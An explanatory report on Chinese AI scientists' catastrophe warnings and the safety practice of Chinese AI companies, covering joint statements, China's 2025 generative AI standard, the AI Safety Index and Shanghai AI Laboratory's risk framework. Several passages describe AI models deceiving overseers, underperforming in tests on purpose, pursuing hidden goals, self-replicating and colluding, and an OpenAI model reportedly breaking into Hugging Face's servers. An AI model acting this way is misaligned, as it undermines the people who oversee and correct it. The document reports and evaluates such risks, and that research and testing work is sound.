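# Chinese scientists' warnings about AI catastrophe and the safety practice of Chinese AI companies

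## The scientists, the companies and what counts as safety practice

Several of China's most senior computer scientists and policy advisers publicly warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that if people do nothing "we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) counts him among the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks.

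The companies that build China's strongest models have published much less on the subject. Two years after Yao's speech, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published safety framework at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Such a framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for, which thresholds matter and what the company will do when a model reaches one. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) reports that 12 companies worldwide published safety frameworks in 2025.

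### The people and the companies

Yao heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, home of the "Yao Class", an undergraduate programme that supplies graduates to some of China's leading AI start-ups. He also leads the university's newer College of AI, and President Xi Jinping has praised his work in a public letter. Xue Lan, another Tsinghua professor, who works on policy, runs the university's institute for international AI governance and is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired the advisory body that issued ethical norms for the Ministry of Science and Technology in 2021, including a call to always keep AI under human control.

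Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu before he joined Tsinghua. He was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that has published its own risk framework, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* In 2026 he became chair of a new AI safety working group at China's main AI standards body, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

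None of the four runs any of the five companies that matter most here:

- Zhipu, a Beijing company that also trades as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. Its shares trade publicly, and a Chinese financial newspaper quoted in China AI News Digest's *China AI News Daily* (2026) calls it the world's first listed large-model company.
- DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control through a 50 billion yuan funding round in 2026 that brought in the Chinese government as an investor, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026).
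- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with Alibaba among its backers, makes the Kimi models.
- Alibaba is a listed e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Its Qwen models became the most downloaded family of language models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in September 2025, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, report.
- ByteDance, the privately held company behind TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, makes the Doubao chatbot.

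These companies work at or close to the frontier. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 arguably qualifies, since independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several composite benchmarks after its release in July 2026, according to *China* (2026), a risk briefing by the consultancy AKE Group.

Kimi K3 is also an open-weight model, as are many models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, run it on their own machines and modify it. That matters for safety because the download does not include filters in the company's own app, and users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The company also cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

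### Two kinds of safety work

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or irreversible harm to society, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The idea also appears in Chinese official documents. A framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, did not rule out that a future AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

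Much of what companies call safety work is meant to keep a product from giving users illegal, offensive or harmful content, rather than to reduce catastrophic risk. Companies usually do this with filters and by training models to refuse requests.

A company that wants to stop its chatbot from spreading ethnic hatred can draw up a list of keywords, train a classifier to catch what the keywords miss, and test the finished product with a few hundred provocative questions. If 95 in 100 answers are acceptable, the product is doing fairly well. Each failure does limited damage, and engineers can patch the filter the next day.

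To find out whether the same model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, the company needs to test the most the model can do. Testers switch off or bypass its refusals, give it tools and repeated attempts, and ask biologists to mark the results. Counting refusals is not enough, since a determined user may persuade the model to answer or, with open weights, train the refusals away. A more demanding test is the human uplift trial, a controlled experiment comparing how far people get with and without the model's help. A pass rate of 95 per cent would not be reassuring here, because one good answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause serious harm. The result also helps the company decide whether to release the model at all.

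The pathogen test is a dangerous-capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, deceive its overseers or act autonomously in harmful ways. The two kinds of work overlap, since a filter that blocks questions about pathogens is a safeguard for a model that people can reach only through the company's servers. But a company can be very good at filtering and still not know what its model could do without the filter.

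### Anquan, and what the 2025 standards test

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, and in official use it also covers control of political content. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's AI speech of July 2026 points out that official safety language may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. For example, CAICT, a state institute that tests AI models, classed sensitive content in the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 as a "content security risk" in a report translated for ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

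The ambiguity between "safety" and "security" also affects the title of the main national standard for generative AI, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The drafters' English title uses the phrase "basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology chose "safety", reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the standard.

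The standard took effect on 1 November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but it has force in practice. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, explains that a company must file a model with the internet regulator before legally launching it in China, and that the model must meet the regulator's standards. It is less clear how strictly officials enforce the more demanding provisions. The Georgetown translators doubt that enforcement will be easy while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so fast.

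An appendix lists 31 risks, and a provider must show that at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled answers contain none of them. They fall into five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | subversion of state power, separatism, promotion of terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
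| Commercial violations | 5 | intellectual property, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | privacy, defamation, harm to health | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services such as medicine | 2 | inaccurate or unreliable answers | 20 |

The full question bank must hold at least 2,000 questions. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, and the first two groups account for 850 of those, about three quarters. Providers also need a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which they update weekly, and a separate set of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Another set of at least 500 questions checks that the model doesn't refuse questions it should answer, on topics such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs.

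No item on the list mentions pathogens, cyberattacks or loss of control. Instructions for making a pathogen would presumably fall under the catch-all for content that the law prohibits, but a provider could fill its question bank without including a question about them. The 90 per cent pass mark is also a product safety threshold, since it allows one bad answer in ten. The standard covers services offered to the public, so it does not apply to a model that a company uses only internally, where a loss of control could also begin. The newsletter AI Safety in China similarly concluded that the 2025 standards, taken together, address current harms but not emerging frontier risks.

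The companies' products reflect this focus on content. The China Media Project asked models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Sample test questions for the standard treat this subject as a threat to national unity. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and praised the government's work for all ethnic groups. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but also praised official policy.

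Some Western researchers see Chinese and international ideas of AI safety converging. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that *anquan* in policy documents has begun to include the existential risks that worry scientists abroad. The China Media Project urges caution about this, but developments in 2026 give his view some support. In May the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk and tell developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, The Straits Times reports. CAICT has added frontier risks to its test suite. Xi spoke of loss of control in July, though the DigiChina contributor doubts that he meant what alignment researchers mean by it. The official meaning of *anquan* is widening, but the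 detailed tests in the 2025 standard are still overwhelmingly about content, so a company that says it takes *anquan* seriously may be referring only to content.

### Signs that concern has become practice

Statements of concern and general promises of safety are weak evidence of a company's safety practice. A staffed safety team, a published policy with thresholds, and a test result that changed a release decision would each be stronger evidence.

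To count as safety practice, a team has to work on catastrophic risk, whatever its department is called. ByteDance formed a top-level department for AI data and safety in 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its duties as sourcing, generating, cleaning and grading training data. This work is useful, but none of the duties described concerns pathogens or loss of control.

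A policy counts as safety practice if it is public and commits the company to something definite. "We will keep our models safe" is too vague to count because it rules nothing out. A company could instead promise, for example, to withhold a model's weights if the model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, and outsiders could later check whether it kept that promise.

Evidence that a company changed a decision is the hardest to find and probably the most telling, because the company has to give something up. Two recent cases come close. In August 2026 Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot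 curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. Both companies acted on a dangerous capability, but it is an open question whether any test result would have led either of them to withhold the weights permanently.

A company could have one of these things without the others. A team may have no say over releases, a policy may never be applied, and a delay may happen only once.

### How the AI Safety Index works

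The most systematic comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it about twice a year. The July 2026 edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The indicators include dangerous-capability evaluations, human uplift trials, watermarks and whistleblower protections.

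Institute staff gather the evidence, and seven outside experts grade the companies. The 2026 panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. Reviewers grade each company from A to F in the domains they know, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averages the grades within each domain and then averages the domain scores.

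Most of the evidence comes from public documents: model reports, research papers, policies, benchmark results and press coverage. The institute also sends each company a 35-question survey. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer in 2026; Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and that it struggles "to distinguish between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". This probably disadvantages Chinese companies more, because they report some of their safety work to a regulator rather than publicly. To offset this, the institute briefs its reviewers on Chinese regulation in each domain.

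The Index is therefore good evidence that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework, but much weaker evidence about what their staff do internally. Its coverage ends on 3 June 2026, before Zhipu's delay and Moonshot's curbs, and it does not grade Moonshot or ByteDance.

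## What Yao, Zhang and Xue have said, and what they asked companies to do

Most of the warnings signed by Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan are joint statements with scientists from other countries. The earliest well-known one is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang signed it, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Singer and colleagues count industry leaders as well as academics among the Chinese signatories. The statement made no specific requests, so company heads could sign it without changing what their companies did.

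Later texts were more specific, especially those of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of closed meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Yao is one of the main conveners. The group met at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, and published a statement each time. Yao signed the first three, according to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and Xue signed two of them. Both signed the Shanghai statement. The dialogues' site, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, also lists Zhang as a signatory.

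Some of the main public statements of these years asked companies to do something, while others spoke only to governments:

| Statement | Asked of governments | Asked of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | No specific request | No specific request |
| Ditchley, October 2023 | Register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies; require independent audits | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety |
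| *Science* article, May 2024 | Build expert oversight bodies; be ready to halt dangerous development | Spend at least a third of AI research budgets on safety; publish "if-then" commitments |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Register powerful models and large training runs; enforce red lines | Demonstrate that their systems will not cross the red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Prepare jointly for emergencies; require safety assurances; fund research on verification | Give authorities a detailed safety case for the most capable models |
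| Shanghai, July 2025 | Agree on red lines that others can verify | Give assurances of safety |
| Red-lines call, September 2025 | Reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 | No direct request |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | No direct request |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary | No direct request |

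### What the companies were asked for

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the article in *Science*, matters most for Chinese companies because Yao, Zhang and Xue all co-wrote it. They warned of large-scale misuse and, in a phrase that Singer and colleagues quote, "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". They asked major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. For a company that spends 3 billion yuan a year on AI research and development, that would be at least 1 billion yuan.

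Their other request would cost companies less. They wrote that until regulation catches up, developers should say in advance which safety measures they will take if their models turn out to have certain dangerous capabilities, and that outsiders should scrutinise these commitments. Such a commitment is very close to a safety framework, so three of the most prominent figures in Chinese AI had asked for these documents two years before the AI Safety Index found none at Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

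The Beijing statement's five red lines rule out AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive the people responsible for them. The statement places the burden of proof on the developer. A company that took this seriously would need to evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities in all five areas. None of these areas is among the 31 risks listed in China's main generative AI standard.

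The 2025 Shanghai statement was more urgent than earlier texts, which had treated loss of control largely as a problem of future systems. It said that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' safety efforts. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai lists the better-known signatories. One of them, Zhu Yibo, co-founded the Chinese AI start-up StepFun and ran part of it. His signature committed him personally, but the statement did not oblige StepFun to publish a framework or test a model.

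"Pacing the Frontier" is the clearest case of a statement without Chinese companies. It appeared on 28 July 2026, days after the news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's servers. The signatories were employees of frontier AI companies, which left out professors such as Yao. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted the ability to slow down if AI begins to automate AI research faster than people can understand the results, and they argued that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They did not ask for a pause. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) provides a copy of the list from the first day. It has 1,134 names, of whom 1,116 worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Several of the other 18 worked at smaller American firms or at Microsoft and Amazon, so at most a handful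 could have worked at Chinese companies.

That absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statement was addressed to the US government (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and an engineer in Hangzhou has little reason to petition Washington. A similar statement from Chinese developers to Beijing would have been more informative. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down, and described its public position as leaning towards openness rather than restraint.

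The three professors have meanwhile stayed involved in international technical work. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zhou Bowen, each in an individual capacity, on the 14-member steering committee for a report on AI safety. The committee also includes a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading, mostly American AI companies, but no representative of a Chinese company.

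### The three men's own views

Yao has used the starkest language. In his July 2024 speech, he spoke of people being "eliminated", described advanced AI as "a new species" many times more powerful than humans, and doubted that we could live with it. He thought the destruction might come from the nature of the machines or from malicious people using them. His prediction was conditional on people doing nothing, and he gave no date.

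A year later, in June 2025, Yao was more precise about the mechanism, saying, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people". He also called for attention to "existential risks". The quotations come from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI has a reason to collect the most alarming Chinese statements, but these quotations are consistent with statements Yao has signed.

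Xue is also worried about loss of control, though he talks about it as a problem of governance. In July 2026 he spoke at a Shanghai forum on frontier and agentic AI safety, whose subjects included open weights and self-improving AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter Pekingnology translated an interview he gave that month to *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. In it, he sorted the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said misuse and loss of control had "already begun to emerge", while the effects on society were only starting to appear because few sectors use AI on a truly large scale.

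Xue said that people now often describe their relationship with AI as a partnership, and he thought AI might become an extraordinarily powerful partner. But he insisted that people must keep ultimate control. He then mentioned, unprompted, that some in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When asked if a pause could work, he did not say yes or no, but described his worry about a cycle in which AI improves itself without human engineers and nobody can tell how capable it will become. "That is a stage that must be avoided", he said.

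Some Chinese companies are deliberately heading towards that stage. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Engineers might still be in charge of a "fully self-training" process, so Zhipu's aim doesn't necessarily contradict Xue's condition. But a company at this point would need to say what it will test and when it will stop.

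Xue has also explained how he thinks governments should deal with companies. Senator Bernie Sanders invited him, Zeng Yi and two Western researchers to a public meeting on existential risk on Capitol Hill in April 2026. I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), Tsinghua's report of the event, describes a joint warning about existential risks. In his own answers, transcribed in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue is milder and never mentions extinction. He described an "agile" approach in which regulators act fast and accept gaps, work with companies rather than pursue them, and avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may be enough, except when there is a clear danger to the public. He cited China's data and security laws, its rules for generative AI, and the companies' voluntary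 commitments as examples of what it had done. He conceded that the system "still has weaknesses and problems".

This is a much lighter demand than the one he put his name to in *Science*. An outsider could check a figure like a third of the research budget, but a nudge leaves the company to decide how far to go. Xue might reply that he was describing Chinese policy to a foreign senator, not his own ideal. He was firmer in the *People's Daily* interview, where he said society could not resign itself to being "pushed along" by the companies that develop large models.

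Zhang, a former president of Baidu, signed the extinction statement and co-wrote the *Science* article. In July 2024, he joined Yoshua Bengio and others at Concordia AI's Shanghai forum on safety research, testing and international cooperation. His support for the one-third demand deserves some weight because he has run a company that would have had to pay for it.

The three differ more on how close the danger is and what follows from it than on whether people could lose control of AI. In 2025, Yao said models would deceive once they became intelligent enough. A year later, Xue said loss of control had begun to appear. This difference may be partly due to timing, since Yao signed the Shanghai statement about present-day systems only weeks after his remark. Yao speaks about survival, while Xue speaks mostly about institutions that can keep up.

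The Ditchley statement, which Yao signed, called for registration to cover open-source copies of powerful models and for red lines that would trigger the shutdown of a system and all its copies. Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't shut down every copy. China has since moved in the opposite direction from the statement, with President Xi urging countries at the 2026 World AI Conference to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. In his interview, Xue praised Xi's vision and argued for helping poorer countries adopt Chinese AI, but he did not say how people would keep ultimate control over open-weight models.

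### How far other senior scientists agree

Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, shares some of Yao, Zhang and Xue's concerns. He was writing about machines that surpass the human brain in 2015, and in 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces how his position developed. He has since said that it is better to strengthen defences, comparing AI to a spear that should be met with a stronger shield rather than blunted. He has also called for as much investment in dealing with risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. His academy has produced little safety research. He expects AI to match people at everything in about 2045, which leaves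 more time than Xue's remarks suggest.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, has a more immediate worry, that neural networks are unreliable and hard to steer. He meant this when he said in 2022 that people had "already lost control" of AI while it was still rudimentary. At the time he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons and pointed to fraud with deepfakes instead. He has since warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops what he calls subjective consciousness, and has said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He wants thorough evaluation and supervision throughout research and development. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

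Others have also warned about AI more recently. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. That July he told the World AI Conference that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", and that rushing to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken oversight. According to Concordia AI, he had not spoken publicly on the subject before. At the same conference, Yu Xiaohui, head of the state testing institute CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

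These names show that the concern reaches well beyond Tsinghua, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers Huang, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen because they are among the most vocal, and it finds some of their thinking underdeveloped. For example, a 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote proposes evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values, then says in the next paragraph that this would be extremely difficult.

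Disagreement in China seems to be more about priorities than about whether the risk exists. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near future, but *AI Safety in China #23* notes that an expert at a national security think tank warned of humans losing control of AI. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026. That month China rejected American talk of extinction as "fearmongering". A columnist in The Straits Times argued in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

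The official position may be shifting. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI pursuing aims people never intended, and that humanity might not survive. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment knows of no stronger warning about existential risk in a publication of that rank, though some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. The article did not call for slowing down.

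Judging by the programme of the World AI Conference, China's main AI event, safety is an established topic there, but attendees spend most of their time on other subjects. The 2025 conference hosted over 100 smaller forums, of which Concordia AI counted 16 on AI safety and governance, up from 15 the year before. Sixth Tone reported that the most common subject in 2026 was applications of AI, followed by computing power.

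### What students at Tsinghua and Peking University think

The next generation of Chinese AI researchers appears to be less worried than Yao. In April 2024 two Peking University researchers surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University, the country's two leading universities. Many of those students will go on to run companies, laboratories and ministries.

| Question | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral or unsure |
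|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6% | 8.7% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than people | 50% | 32.6% | 17.5% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35.2% | 43.3% | 21% |
| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19% |

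Half the students expected AI to overtake human intelligence, but only about one in six thought it could threaten human existence. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with those of people) came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Tsinghua students were less likely than Peking University students to believe that AI would ever surpass people, although Yao, Zhang and Xue all teach at Tsinghua.

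Surveillance was the AI risk that concerned students most, with 27 per cent of first choices, and existential risk came second. About 61 per cent disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. More than a third would have accepted a worldwide pause, considerably more than feared for human survival.

The survey's respondents were self-selected. The researchers recruited them through online message boards open only to each university's students and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan. Probably few of them were AI specialists. The survey also predates reasoning models and capable AI agents, and opinion may have changed since. Its main result still agrees with other polls, which find Chinese respondents among the most optimistic about AI in the world. Xue's explanation is that Europe and America remember the pain of earlier industrial revolutions,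 while China received those technologies once they were mature.

The Center for Long-Term AI separately surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields. It found that 76 per cent thought "strong AI" was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050. Someone who expects strong AI only after 2050 can agree with Yao about the danger and still see no reason to change this year's research budget.

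### What "elite concern" can fairly mean

Yao, Xue, Zhang and Zeng Yi recur as signatories of the joint statements, so four statements signed by them represent the opinion of one group. It would be too strong to say that China's AI elite is worried about catastrophe, and the student survey is evidence against that claim.

Several of China's most senior AI scientists and advisers regard loss of control as a serious danger, have said so in China as well as abroad, and have access to government and Party leaders. Xue advises the State Council, Zheng has briefed the Politburo, and Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian pioneer of neural networks, met Shanghai's Party secretary in July 2025. They can put a subject on the political agenda, but they do not control the companies' budgets or release dates, and the people who control those have seldom signed the scientists' warnings.

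## Shanghai AI Laboratory and its risk framework

Unlike Yao, Zhang and Xue, Zhou Bowen runs an institution with its own researchers, computing power and models. Under him, Shanghai AI Laboratory has done much of what the scientists' statements asked of developers. Its staff have named dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and tested other developers' models. But it is a state-backed research body and cannot make a company delay a release.

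*Chinese AISI Counterparts* lists Shanghai AI Laboratory among the Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. The laboratory also belongs to CnAISDA, the association that presents itself as China's counterpart to those institutes. Its safety projects include a method for proving mathematically that code written by AI agents is correct, and SafeWork-R1, a model trained to reason about safety before it answers.

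### The 45-degree principle

Zhou first presented his "45-degree law" at the World AI Conference in July 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu et al., 2024), which he co-authored, set it out in writing that December. Its graph has capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. A 45-degree line marks the ideal path, on which safety improves at the same rate as capability. A system below the line is more capable than it is safe, and Yang and colleagues think AI development is already well below it.

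The most dangerous part of the graph is the bottom right, where capability is high and safety is low. Yang and colleagues place the five red lines from the scientists' Beijing statement there. A yellow line gives early warning that a model is getting close to them. Models need only basic testing until they cross the yellow line, after which they need stricter assurance.

The picture is easy to remember but hard to apply, because Yang and colleagues introduce it without units on either axis, and the angle of a line depends on the units. Suppose a new model can complete tasks twice as long as its predecessor could, and refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests instead of 90. The failure rate has halved, so safety has arguably kept pace with capability. But measured by the share of requests refused, safety has improved by only about 6 per cent.

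The line is also ambiguous, since it could describe levels of capability and safety or the rates at which they improve. A developer that starts far below the line and then improves capability and safety equally fast will stay just as far below it. Yang and colleagues allow "some flexibility" within a defined range, but they do not say how wide the range is. The graph also doesn't show whether a developer below the line should slow down work on capability or spend more on safety.

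This vagueness may have made the principle easier for officials to endorse, since they can do so without choosing between growth and caution. Concordia AI reports that in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at China's state planning agency, cited the principle as a leading domestic example of thinking about frontier safety.

*上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (Fan and Jiang, 2026) reports a July 2026 interview in which Zhou compared AI development to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs safe footing. He said climbers should not ignore danger to reach the summit, but should not stand still for the sake of safety either. He also compared AI to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people once it has grown. The climbing comparison seems to leave little room for stopping, which the laboratory's own framework calls for in the worst cases.

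### From the principle to thresholds

In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI published the first edition of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guideline for developers of general-purpose models. Developers who follow it identify the risks, set thresholds, analyse the model, assign it to a risk zone, act to reduce the risk, and make people responsible for overseeing the process.

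The laboratory published its first test results at the same time, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). They cover seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation, deception by the model, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents.

The framework's red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and its yellow lines are concrete scenarios that could lead to them. Evaluators judge how close a model is to these lines by considering together where people will use it, who or what could cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible.

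For example, two models might be equally good at writing code that exploits security flaws. The first is available only to a bank's security team, through a server that records every request. Anyone, including criminals, can download the second. Both models have the same enabling capability, but the deployment environment and threat source are much worse for the second, so its developer should act at a lower level of capability.

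The result determines the model's zone. Developers can deploy a green-zone model routinely as long as they keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, developers should suspend its development, deployment or both until they have adequately reduced the risk.

The laboratory and Concordia AI published a second edition of the framework in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes its main provisions. The second edition sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Under this edition, developers of yellow-zone models should check who their customers are, filter requests and answers, and track where and how people use the model. It also covers risk committees, review boards and lines of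 responsibility inside the company.

The framework comes close to the "if-then" commitments that the article in *Science* called on companies to publish, but the laboratory wrote it for other developers, who have not promised to follow it.

### What the 2025 tests found

The laboratory's 2025 tests covered 18 models. Eight were Chinese, with six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek. The other ten came from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. The tests included no models from Zhipu, Moonshot or ByteDance.

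| Risk | What the testers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Breaking into test servers; turning a security flaw into a working attack without help | All models green |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; hazardous knowledge and willingness to share it | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
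| Deception | Lying under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests | Most green, several reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most green, several reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion | Groups of agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

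No model reached a red zone. The green result for AI research is less reassuring than it looks, because the test was about hidden goals and did not measure how much research a model could do on its own. That ability matters most for the self-improvement cycle that Xue fears.

The testers put most models in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the framework says developers should deploy yellow-zone models only under control. But 13 of the 18 models were open-weight, so some of those in the yellow zone were almost certainly already available for anyone to download. If the yellow line is in the right place, the developers of those models had already given up the control that the framework calls for. But the line is probably too low to guide a release decision if most ordinary models cross it without causing serious harm.

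The laboratory acknowledged that its biological and chemical tests were inconclusive and said that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. The tests measured both a model's knowledge and whether it refused to provide it, but the refusal results mean little for open-weight models.

Newer models also scored gradually worse on safety for cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion. Since newer models are generally more capable, this is the opposite of what the 45-degree principle calls for.

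### What changed in the 2026 tests

In a second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models available by the end of January. This time the eight Chinese models came from Zhipu, Moonshot, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax, and none came from DeepSeek. The five foreign models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

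They updated five of the seven risk areas and left out collusion and biological and chemical misuse. It was therefore still uncertain whether most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang Ya-Qin had said in a lecture two months earlier that the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium.

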